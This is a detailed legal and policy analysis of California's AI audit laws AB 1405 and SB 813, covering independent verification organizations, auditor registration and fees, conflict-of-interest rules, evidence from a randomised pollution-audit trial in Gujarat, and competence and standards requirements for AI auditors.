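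Under that plan, the Attorney General would designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, which would certify AI models and applications. Certification was valuable because it helped developers defend themselves in court. In the bill's first AI version, it was an affirmative defence, meaning that a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the product was certified at the time. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an amended version that weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

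Suppose a certified diagnostic program misses a tumour and the patient sues the developer. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes the developer was careful, and the patient has to bring evidence that it wasn't. Developers would have had a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers could have competed for them. As some protection against this, the bill let the Attorney General revoke a body's designation if a product it had certified caused significant harm, though that would come too late for the first people harmed.

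In January 2026 legislators removed the presumption. They also replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission and renamed the private bodies, which would still have certified AI models, as independent verification organizations. A Senate floor analysis from that month lists opponents with very different interests, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Consumer Attorneys of California and TechEquity Action, a supporter of AB 1405 in 2025. TechNet complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was fair, because without the presumption a developer would have gained little from certification.

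By July 2026 the plan called for two tiers of standards. Ordinary registered auditors would check whether systems met minimum standards for obeying state law, and IVOs would check whether systems went well beyond them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the IVOs "effectively super-auditors". The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to oversee standards for every industry that uses AI. Before the final votes in August, legislators dropped the commission and both tiers, and let the agency choose IVOs.

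### What SB 813 requires now

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs, its application requirements and its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, according to the enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy. The criteria must at least cover whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods, whether it has enough technical experts, how it manages conflicts of interest and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

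Applicants for designation must demonstrate their competence, which AB 1405 doesn't require of ordinary auditors. They must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as misrepresentation, poor documentation or lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold a developer's confidential test results or have access to an unreleased model.

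The agency must also convene working groups to help with the standards and criteria, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers would be among the IVOs' customers and would benefit from easy criteria. Including competitors may reduce the risk that one company shapes the criteria to suit itself, but the companies could still all prefer weak criteria.

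Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods and describes changes to its application information, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. The enacted law doesn't require the report to include anything the IVO has learned about AI systems, including whether any have failed. The 2025 plan would have required yearly reports on the capabilities of AI models, the risks that certifiers had observed and the combined results of their assessments.

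In court, an audit now counts for much less than certification would have. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's use of a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the tumour example, the developer could tell the jury about the audit, the patient could argue that the auditor never tested the program on that type of scan, and the jury would weigh this with the other evidence. A court would probably have allowed most of this anyway, so the clause mainly confirms that an audit alone doesn't protect a developer from liability. It is also unclear which standards the clause covers, since the agency no longer has to publish standards for audits. It might mean the existing standards that the agency considers when it writes its criteria for IVOs.

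SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The law also doesn't reserve any work for IVOs, so for now the designation is mainly a mark of quality. It could become more valuable if a later law required audits by IVOs, or if the state favoured such audits when buying AI. StateScoop reports that California recently began requiring AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content. An IVO's assessment would be one way for vendors to show that they had done so.

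### Whether an IVO must also register

AB 1405 and SB 813 define a covered AI audit in the same words, but SB 813 has no clear rule on whether an independent verification organization (IVO) must also join AB 1405's registry. That seems to depend on the IVO's work. An IVO that checks a developer's compliance with its own SB 53 framework has to register, because AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditing makes no exception for IVOs, but one that only tests what a model can do probably doesn't.

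SB 813's definitions suggest the opposite, because they treat every IVO as conducting covered audits. But SB 813 also lets an IVO "register with the agency" without auditing compliance with state law. "Register" could refer to AB 1405's registry, or it could be left over from an earlier draft of SB 813, which called IVOs "registered" before legislators changed the word to "designated". Either way, legislators evidently expected some IVOs to do no compliance audits.

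Registration also can't always come before designation. The agency's criteria for IVOs are due a year before the registry, so the agency could designate an IVO in 2028, when there might be no registry to join, though SB 813 sets no deadline for the first designation. That IVO would then have to register by 1 January 2029 to do covered AI audits. It would have to describe its methods to the same agency twice, unless the agency let it reuse its application. SB 813 encourages such reuse by requiring the agency to avoid duplicate paperwork where practicable.

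A firm that loses one status doesn't automatically lose the other. If the agency ended an IVO's designation because its experts had left, the firm would stay on the registry and could keep selling covered AI audits, unless the agency also found that the firm had violated AB 1405. A customer who had read only the registry might not know that the designation had ended.

### What registration might cost

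The only official cost estimate is still the agency's figure of $5 million to $10 million a year from August 2025. If fees had to cover all of it, each auditor's share would depend on how many registered:

| Registered auditors | Annual fee if costs are $5 million | Annual fee if costs are $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

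A large accounting firm could pay any of these fees. For a specialist firm with five clients a year, a $100,000 fee would add $20,000 to the cost of each audit, and many such firms would probably stop doing covered AI audits. Their leaving would increase the fee for the rest. If half of 500 firms left because of a $10,000 fee, the other half would have to pay $20,000 each to raise the same total.

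No one seems to have counted the AI audit firms in California or the United States. The nearest figure is from Britain, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms sold AI assurance, 84 of them specialists. Assurance is a much wider category than auditing and includes software for testing models, so a law like AB 1405 would require far fewer of these firms to register. California's trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing the bill, which is hard to reconcile with reports that many companies already buy such audits. A plausible guess is that between 50 and a few hundred firms would register in the first year, but this depends a lot on how many accounting firms do.

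Actual fees could be much lower than in the table. AB 1405 caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover it, so the Legislature could pay part of it from the general budget. The estimate may also be out of date, because the agency made it before the bill covered voluntary audits, which will mean more registrants and probably more complaints. But the enacted version sends complaints about accountants to the California Board of Accountancy once the agency has found a violation, and some of the estimate was for start-up work that won't recur every year.

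The agency could charge small firms less, since the law refers to "fees" and doesn't require a flat rate. This wouldn't raise much unless there were many large firms. With 90 small firms at $5,000 each, ten large ones would have to pay $455,000 each to reach $5 million. California's constitution also limits how much the fees could vary, because a charge can count as a tax if the state can't show that it is reasonably related to the payer's share of the burdens or benefits.

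The PCAOB avoids most of this problem. Audit firms pay fees that cover processing their applications and annual reports, while listed companies and securities brokers pay for most of the rest, including inspections. AB 1405 lets the agency charge only auditors. Inspections on the PCAOB's model would be hard to fund from auditors' fees alone, even at a small fraction of the PCAOB's 2025 budget of about $400 million.

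The agency can't use AB 1405's fees to vet IVOs, because the money may only be spent on administering AB 1405. Earlier drafts of SB 813 included a power to charge fees, but legislators removed it. The agency will therefore charge for registration, which involves little checking, while taxpayers will apparently have to pay for designating IVOs, which takes much more work.

### A registry that opens on the day the ban begins

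Suppose the agency uses all the time it has and opens the registry on 1 January 2029, the day the ban starts. A firm that began checking a developer's SB 53 controls in November 2028 and expects to finish in February is now conducting a covered AI audit without being registered, though it has had no chance to register. It has to stop work, and it should also take down the web page that offers such audits, because the ban covers offers too.

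The law doesn't specify when registration takes effect, so it's unclear how long the firm would have to wait. If filing the required information is enough, the firm could resume work the same day. If the agency must first process the application and issue a number, the delay could last weeks, because every other auditor in the state would be applying at the same time. AB 1405 has no deadline for processing applications, no provisional registration and no exception for audits already under way. A companion chatbot operator that was late with its first child safety audit, also due on 1 January 2029, might have no auditor who could legally finish it.

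The July 2025 draft had the same problem, but it mattered much less while the bill covered only mandatory audits, of which there were hardly any. Senators kept the matching dates when they extended the bill to voluntary audits.

The agency can avoid the problem by opening registration early. The law requires it to open "no later than" 1 January 2029, so it could take applications in the autumn of 2028. Its duty to issue numbers begins on 1 January, but it could prepare them beforehand. It could also adopt a regulation that treats an auditor as registered once the auditor has filed a complete application.

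It would be worse if the registry opened late, which could happen if the Legislature doesn't provide start-up money in time. The ban starts on a fixed date even if the registry isn't open, so the law, read literally, would bar everyone from conducting covered AI audits in California. A court would be unlikely to punish an auditor for failing to join a registry that didn't exist, and California's Civil Code includes the maxim that "the law never requires impossibilities." Cautious firms might still stop auditing, since few would want to rely on a maxim, and their clients might not accept a report from an auditor who was technically breaking the law.

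## Independence from the company being audited

Since almost anyone can register, AB 1405 relies on rules of conduct to keep auditors honest. Most of these rules concern the auditor's ties to the company it audits, which normally chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it.

The law requires registered auditors to follow standards of "independence, objectivity, and integrity" but doesn't define these terms. Auditors in other fields use them in fairly settled ways. *Independence* means having no ties that could sway the auditor, such as shares in the auditee. Accountants add that an auditor must also look independent, because readers of a report can find out about the shares but can't tell whether they swayed the auditor. *Objectivity* means weighing the evidence without favouring anyone. It is distinct from independence, since a shareholder might still weigh the evidence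 fairly and someone with no ties might go easy on a developer because she admires its products. *Integrity* means honesty, including refusing to sign a report that the auditor knows is misleading.

### The rules one by one

The enacted text on CalMatters begins with a general test. An auditor must turn down a covered AI audit if any of its financial, business, employment or other interests or relationships would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. The test doesn't require proof that the auditor actually favored the company. But the law doesn't list any shareholding, loan or family tie that automatically fails the test, so auditors will often have to guess whether a relationship disqualifies them.

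A strict reading of the test could rule out every audit that the audited company pays for. The law therefore provides that reasonable compensation for a covered AI audit is not "by itself" a prohibited interest. The phrase "by itself" still allows an objection when the fee comes with something else, such as a promise of consulting work.

Auditors also may not evaluate their own work. The ban covers any system, process, control or assessment that the auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee. For example, a consultancy that built a chatbot's age check can't later audit whether the check is adequate.

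While taking part in an audit, a person may not seek, solicit, negotiate for or accept a job with the auditee. An auditor also may not assign someone to an audit if, during the previous 12 months, the auditee employed that person in a position with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit.

Auditors must also use independent, objective and impartial judgment in planning the audit, carrying it out and reporting the findings. This duty concerns the work itself, so an auditor with no conflicting interests can still break it. Suppose an auditor plans to check five model releases and the developer asks it to skip one. Agreeing because that release was only a name change is a professional judgment, but agreeing to keep the client happy breaks the duty, although this would be hard to prove later.

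The agency may add further standards, and licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

### What changed from the 2025 draft

The July 2025 draft had fewer rules on independence, but some of them were stricter.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest in the auditee | Not allowed, except pay for an audit | Not allowed if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence or objectivity |
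| Business and other ties | No rule | Same test |
| Self-review | No rule | Not allowed |
| Seeking a job with the auditee during the audit | No rule | Not allowed |
| Taking a job with the auditee afterwards | Not allowed for 12 months | Allowed |
| Auditing a recent employer | Not allowed for 12 months | Not allowed for 12 months if the job materially involved the subject of the audit |
| Impartial judgment | No rule | Required |
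| Knowing misrepresentation in a report | Expressly banned | No express ban |

The bill as introduced in February 2025 already had the 12-month ban on taking a job with the auditee. In April, the Assembly privacy committee added the rule on former employees to "further restrict the revolving door". Its staff also noticed that the original wording would have stopped an auditor from auditing the same company more than once. Bauer-Kahan had not intended this and agreed to amend the bill to allow repeat audits. The enacted law does not limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

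The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff said the two 12-month rules were meant to "prevent possible collusion". Legislators dropped the ban on later jobs in August 2026 and haven't explained why. One plausible reason is California's long-standing policy of letting people change jobs freely. The state voids most contracts that stop somebody from working for a particular company, and the 2025 draft had to override that law expressly. A shortage of AI experts may have been another.

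This ban might not have worked well, although losing it looks like the biggest loosening. It applied to "an enrolled AI auditor", which would usually have been a firm, so a firm's employee could have argued that she had never enrolled and was free to join the auditee. The enacted rules on jobs avoid this problem by referring to individuals.

The draft's rule on financial interests was clearer than the enacted test because owning even one share in the auditee would have disqualified an auditor. But the draft rule did not cover other ties, such as a joint venture between the two firms or a marriage between their chief executives. The enacted test is less strict about small shareholdings, though it is stricter about almost everything else.

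Legislators removed the ban on knowing misrepresentation, which is odd for a law that mentions integrity. An auditor who lies in a report presumably still breaks the duty of impartial judgment. The law also requires a signed statement that the audit followed its rules, and that statement would be false, but a direct ban would be simpler to enforce.

Independence was one of the few subjects on which supporters and opponents of the bill agreed. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy hoped that the first version's conflict-of-interest rules would prevent "egregious manipulation" of results, and called its requirements a starting point. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, four trade groups that opposed the bill wrote that auditors' independence mattered perhaps even more than their being third parties. The August rewrite partly addressed the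 trade groups' objection.

### Clients, bonuses and donors

Suppose a small firm earns $4 million a year, $3 million of it from auditing one AI developer, and each invoice is reasonable. The allowance for reasonable pay covers only the pay itself. The fear of losing three quarters of its income next year is a bigger threat to the firm's judgment, and a court could well treat its dependence on the developer as a separate business interest, though the firm could argue that the allowance settles the matter. The firm's position is weaker still if some of the $3 million is for consulting, because the allowance covers only pay for covered AI audits.

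Other fields limit the share of an audit firm's annual fees that can come from one client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that the usual benchmark is 10% or 15%. They doubt that these figures suit frontier AI, because there are so few developers. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one below 15%. A firm that also audited hospitals or companion chatbots could meet the limit more easily.

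AB 1405 doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, though the agency could set a limit. Until it does, a firm that gets 75% of its income from one developer should probably decline to audit that developer. If the firm accepts, outsiders may never find out about the conflict, because the registry doesn't show auditors' clients or income. A low percentage doesn't guarantee independence. Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron, about $52 million in 2000, were less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on it far more.

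Suppose a developer offers $200,000 for an audit and another $100,000 if the auditor finds no deficiencies. AB 1405 doesn't mention fees that depend on the result, whereas SB 813 expressly bans them for IVOs. The auditor could argue that legislators deliberately left the ban out of AB 1405. This argument would probably fail, because few financial interests are more likely to impair objectivity, and a bonus for a clean report is hardly reasonable compensation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses agreements between developers and outside evaluators, treats avoiding such payments as a minimum condition of independence.

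A flat fee is better than a bonus for favourable findings, but it doesn't make an auditor fully independent. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still expect future work, or continued access to the developer's models, to depend on favourable findings. A developer that can change auditors every year can therefore put pressure on its auditor without offering a bonus.

Nonprofits can have a similar problem with donors. For example, a nonprofit auditor might get $3 million of its $5 million budget from a donor who owns $200 million of shares in the developer. If the nonprofit owned no shares itself, it would probably have passed the 2025 draft's rule. It could fail the enacted test, which also covers "other" relationships, because the donor would lose money from a critical report and could respond by ending the grants. If the donor gave 2% of the budget and held the shares through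 an index fund, few people would expect the relationship to matter. Between these cases, relevant facts would include whether the donor sits on the nonprofit's board and whether the grants are already guaranteed for several years.

Donors could also bias an audit against the developer, for example if they own shares in a rival or want AI development to stop. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which evaluators can manage through disclosure and recusal. AB 1405's test treats ties that make an auditor too harsh the same as ties that make it too lenient. Under the test, disclosing a serious conflict isn't enough to let an auditor proceed.

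### Auditing a framework that the auditor helped write

A developer might hire a firm in 2028 to draft its SB 53 safety framework, including a rule that a safety committee must review danger tests before each release. The next year, the developer asks the same firm to audit whether it follows the framework. The firm might argue that it would be evaluating the developer's conduct rather than its own work. That argument has some merit if the audit only checks whether the committee met before each release.

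Even so, the ban on self-review very probably applies. The firm designed the committee's review process for the developer, and the audit requires the firm to evaluate that process. The firm would also have to interpret its own wording and, if the rule proved unworkable, criticise something it had sold. The ban has no time limit, so it would still exclude the firm ten years later if the developer were still using what the firm wrote.

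The word "materially" allows small contributions. A firm that spent an afternoon commenting on a draft could probably still do the audit. A firm that wrote only the chapter on incident response could perhaps audit the rest of the framework if it didn't have to judge that chapter.

The ban may be more inconvenient for testing laboratories. Developers hire them to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and a framework can depend on those tests. If the same laboratory later audits whether the developer assessed dangers as promised, it may have to evaluate its own assessments, which the ban expressly covers. It might therefore have to choose between testing a developer's models and auditing the developer. The safeguard makes sense, but it could exclude from auditing some of the people who know the models best.

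AB 1405 requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix the deficiencies they find. If the developer adopts one of these measures and hires the same auditor again, the auditor will have to examine its own suggestion. Legislators can hardly have meant an auditor to disqualify itself by following the law, so a general suggestion, such as restricting who can copy a model's weights, should be acceptable. An auditor that goes on to design the new access system in detail would probably be disqualified from auditing it.

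### Moving between the auditor and the developer

AB 1405 allows an auditor to take a job with the developer after the audit ends, but prohibits her from negotiating for one during the audit. A lead auditor who delivers her report on a Monday and starts work at the developer on Tuesday has almost certainly broken this rule, but the evidence would be in emails and phone records that neither side has any reason to volunteer. She could also avoid suspicion by waiting a few weeks before starting the job.

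The rule also covers only what the auditor does. A manager at the developer could mention during the audit that the company likes to hire good auditors, and the auditor could remember the remark without responding. The law doesn't require her to tell her firm about it or to leave the audit.

The 2025 draft would have made an auditor wait a year before taking a job with a developer she had audited. The wait reduces the temptation without removing it, because the job is worth less to her and she is less useful to the developer. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts the audit firm instead. A firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The person can take the job, but the company then has to find another auditor. The agency could perhaps adopt a similar standard without restricting anyone's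 choice of job.

An engineer who ran a developer's danger tests and left 11 months ago can't take part in an audit of those tests. Under this rule, one who worked on its billing software could join the audit straight away. After 13 months, the rule no longer bars the test engineer either, but AB 1405's general test still applies, and the most likely obstacle is owning shares in the developer. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies may find them hard to sell quickly. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. AB 1405's general test refers to the auditor's interests, not those of its staff, but it would achieve little if it ignored the people who do the work.

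The 12 months are counted back from the day the firm assigns the person, not from the events the audit examines. An engineer who left the auditee in February 2029 could therefore join an audit in March 2030 that covers tests she ran in January 2029. The self-review ban might prevent this if "the auditor's own work" includes what an individual did before joining the firm, but the text is unclear on this. The 12-month rule covers only people the auditee employed. A contractor who designed the same tests for the auditee might fall outside it, in which case only the general test would apply.

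*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that a stricter rule excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors and someone without such ties leads the audit. AB 1405 doesn't seem to allow this for the first 12 months, since it bars the firm from giving those employees any role in the audit. The firm could still interview them as witnesses.

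### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under all of these rules, the company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor. It is usually hard to measure how much this distorts audits, because nobody knows what a fully independent auditor would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) solved this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by studying pollution, which a second team can measure again.

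Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution board. The board has to recertify auditors every two years and can remove those who file false reports. But regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

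The sample was all 473 factories that had to have such audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning
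- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention.

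The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them. This suggests that the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the new system, although the comparison within firms was less conclusive when researchers looked at the gap between audits and repeat measurements. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, presumably because they expected the pollution board to receive accurate reports.

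The new system did not end false reporting. In 39% of audits, the particle reading was still just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat measurements.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat measurements do little if a lenient auditor can still win more clients, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

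### Evidence from finance

The closest evidence from finance is about credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agency that rates them, though some agencies charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared one agency of each kind on the same companies. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake. Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other differences may explain part of the results.

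Audits of company accounts are harder to study, because accounts depend on judgments that a second team can't check just by taking measurements. Financial auditors also have reasons to be honest that Gujarat's auditors lacked. Investors can sue them, the PCAOB inspects their work, and losing a single client rarely threatens a large firm. Financial auditors therefore probably file false reports less often than the auditors in the pollution trial did.

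Governments have been reluctant to change who pays auditors. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress restricted what else audit firms could sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Congress did move the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. AB 1405 has no such rule, so the manager whose controls need auditing can choose the auditor.

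### How far this applies to AI auditors

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors, and they also depend on developers for access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A pollution auditor who lost one factory could look for another, but an evaluator of frontier models has only a few developers to turn to. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to cut off their access. Several of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know this pressure first-hand, though such organisations would also benefit from new sources of funding.

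For now, the case for worrying about AI auditors rests on incentives and on evidence from other fields, neither of which measures how often AI evaluators soften their findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* calls for research on how conflicts of interest, unconscious bias and working conditions affect evaluators' judgments.

The effect in Gujarat probably wouldn't be the same size for AI audits. Factories there wanted clean reports because the pollution board could have their electricity cut off. A company that voluntarily buys an AI audit to find its own weaknesses has little reason to want a lenient auditor, while a developer that wants a clean audit to show customers, or to support its statements about its SB 53 framework, has much more reason to want one. The child safety audits under SB 1119 are the most similar to Gujarat's,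 because operators must have them and can choose the auditor.

Repeating an audit to check its findings would also be harder for AI. Two honest auditors might disagree about whether a safety committee's review before a release was thorough enough, and a model may have changed between the two audits. A second auditor could still easily confirm from the minutes whether the committee met before the release, or test again whether a chatbot stops after an hour.

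Random assignment also depends on the number of auditors. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI. They estimate that two of the nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, have about 21 to 50 people and about 15 to 20 people. With so few organisations, random assignment could easily give a developer an auditor that lacks the right skills or has just tested a competitor's unreleased model. Random assignment would be more practical for companion chatbots, which more firms could audit.

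### Remedies that AB 1405 lacks

AB 1405 includes none of the four changes tested in Gujarat, and the agency could probably add only one of them by itself.

| Change tested in Gujarat | Position under AB 1405 | Could the agency add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The auditee can choose its auditor | Probably not |
| Flat pay from a central fund | The auditee usually pays | Probably not |
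| Repeat checks on a random sample | Not required | Perhaps, as a professional standard |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Not required | Probably not |

The agency can add standards for auditors but not for the companies that hire them, so it couldn't easily make a developer accept an assigned auditor or pay into a fund. It may spend registration fees only on administering the law. It could more easily require repeat checks, because that requirement would apply only to auditors, although accountants might be exempt.

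The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators could be financially independent of any particular developer. Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to contribute to a pool. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers, by business customers or through an industry levy. They don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year.

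Each alternative has a weakness. Insurers want accurate estimates of the risks they cover, but they have less reason to care about harms that nobody can claim for. A central fund would make whoever runs it the auditor's most important client. Developers would still control access to their models, whoever paid for the audit.

Disclosure would be much easier to introduce. Illinois requires auditors of large frontier developers to disclose in their reports any conflicts of interest among the people on the audit and their procedures for managing conflicts. AB 1405 doesn't require this. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a more detailed checklist, which covers the auditors' relationships with the organisation, any previous payments from it, how the auditors were selected and whether independent third parties took part in the selection. The agency could turn most of these items into a standard. Disclosure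 doesn't remove the incentive to please the client, but a customer who learns that an auditor gets most of its income from the developer can treat the report with more caution.

The agency could also limit how many years an auditor may keep the same client. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. The benefit may also be small if the audited company still chooses the replacement. Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three years in a row with the same client, and false reports were still common.

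## Competence, audit standards and the rule for accountants

An auditor with no ties to a developer can still miss a serious problem because it lacks the expertise or uses a poor method. AB 1405 therefore requires registered auditors to put a competent team on each covered AI audit and to follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist. Licensed accountants can meet the competence requirement by following their profession's rules instead.

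### What a competent team needs

The enacted text posted on CalMatters requires the people conducting an audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to perform it competently, including any specialised expertise the audit's subject and scope require. The 2025 draft had no such rule.

The word "collectively" means that no one person needs all the expertise. Suppose a developer's SB 53 framework promises that staff will test each new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A firm auditing this promise needs people who, between them, can read release logs, understand such tests, and gather and weigh evidence. If the audit also covers the quality of the tests, the team probably needs a biologist too.

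An outside specialist can presumably fill one of these roles if the firm assigns them to the audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, similarly advises that auditors need a working knowledge of AI but may have to bring in technical help for tasks such as deciphering algorithms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this guidance in its April 2025 analysis of the bill. An AI system probably can't fill one of the roles, because the law refers to "individuals". The firm could use a model to search a million log entries, but somebody on the team would have to know enough to tell whether the search had worked.

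The firm decides for itself whether its team is competent. Several professional bodies certify people in AI auditing, but AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to hold a certificate or name the team in the report. Illinois requires auditors of large frontier developers to list the personnel involved, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A Californian company that wants to know who will do the work should ask before signing the contract.

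Because the expertise an audit requires depends on its scope, a firm without a security specialist can leave security out of the audit. That is better than having amateurs examine it, but a developer with weak security could choose such a firm so that its security isn't examined.

### When no suitable standard exists

The enacted text on CalMatters also requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system or model in question, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

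The word "standard" can mean rules for how auditors work, such as how to choose a sample, or a list of what a company should have in place. Auditors call the list *criteria*. In a covered AI audit, the main criteria come from California law or from a safety framework that the law makes binding. AB 1405's duty concerns how auditors "conduct" audits, so "standard" there most naturally means rules for auditors.

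Legislators changed the duty twice. The bill as introduced required "generally accepted industry best practices", and the July 2025 draft required widely recognised standards, with no exception for subjects that lacked them. Senators added the exception in August 2026. It is probably necessary, since auditors can't follow standards that don't exist.

Suppose a company runs thousands of AI agents that give each other instructions, and it hires a firm to audit how staff supervise them. If there is a recognised standard on sampling but none on supervising groups of agents, the firm must follow the one on sampling. The duty to follow recognised standards requires nothing for the rest of the audit, so the firm can invent its own method there. It must still use a competent team, exercise impartial judgment and keep the documents that support its results.

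In a March 2024 report on AI accountability, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended a stronger fallback. It said that auditors without consensus standards should "show their work so that they too are subject to evaluation." Senate staff quoted this advice in their August 2026 analyses of AB 1405. The advice applied most obviously to the operating procedure that each auditor must file, but senators had already weakened that requirement.

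### The operating procedure

The standard operating procedure that each auditor files for the public registry must cite any standards the auditor applies, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), accountancy bodies or a California agency. It must also describe the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods.

The July 2025 draft, which AGORA preserves, required more.

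| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Enough detail for a third party to assess whether audits follow recognised standards | References to any standards the auditor applies |
| Claims of accuracy | Documents that substantiate them | A description of their basis |
| Trade secrets | No provision for redaction | Reasonable redactions allowed |

Suppose an auditor claims that its method finds 95% of missing safety controls. The draft would have required it to file something like the results of a trial in which it looked for planted faults. Under the enacted law, it can write that the figure comes from "an internal validation exercise". If an auditor makes no such claims and applies no outside standards, its procedure could fit on half a page, because it has no validation to describe and no standards to reference.

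If auditors published their full procedures, a developer could tidy the records it knew would be sampled and neglect the rest, and competitors could copy a small firm's method, which may be its main asset. Legislators could have dealt with both problems by requiring auditors to file the full procedure with the agency and publish a summary. The agency might still be able to require more detail by regulation, on the ground that a list of references is not a "procedure".

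### What current standards can test

Most published AI standards are for companies that build or use AI, not for auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance (2025) counted more than 20 AI standards from the joint committee that writes them for ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but complained that there were no comprehensive standards for how to conduct AI audits.

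The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how companies manage AI. It requires a company to have policies and procedures, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave out any it can justify as unnecessary. A certifier can confirm that these routines exist and that staff follow them, but the certificate doesn't establish that any particular model is safe, because the company largely sets its own limits on acceptable risk.

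ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies only to bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general ISO rules for certification bodies and sets out what their auditors must know about AI. It is one of the few published standards on the competence of AI auditors, but the software alliance's letter, written a month later, doesn't mention it. A firm that checks compliance with SB 53 could borrow its competence requirements, though it would be hard to argue that AB 1405 obliges the firm to do so.

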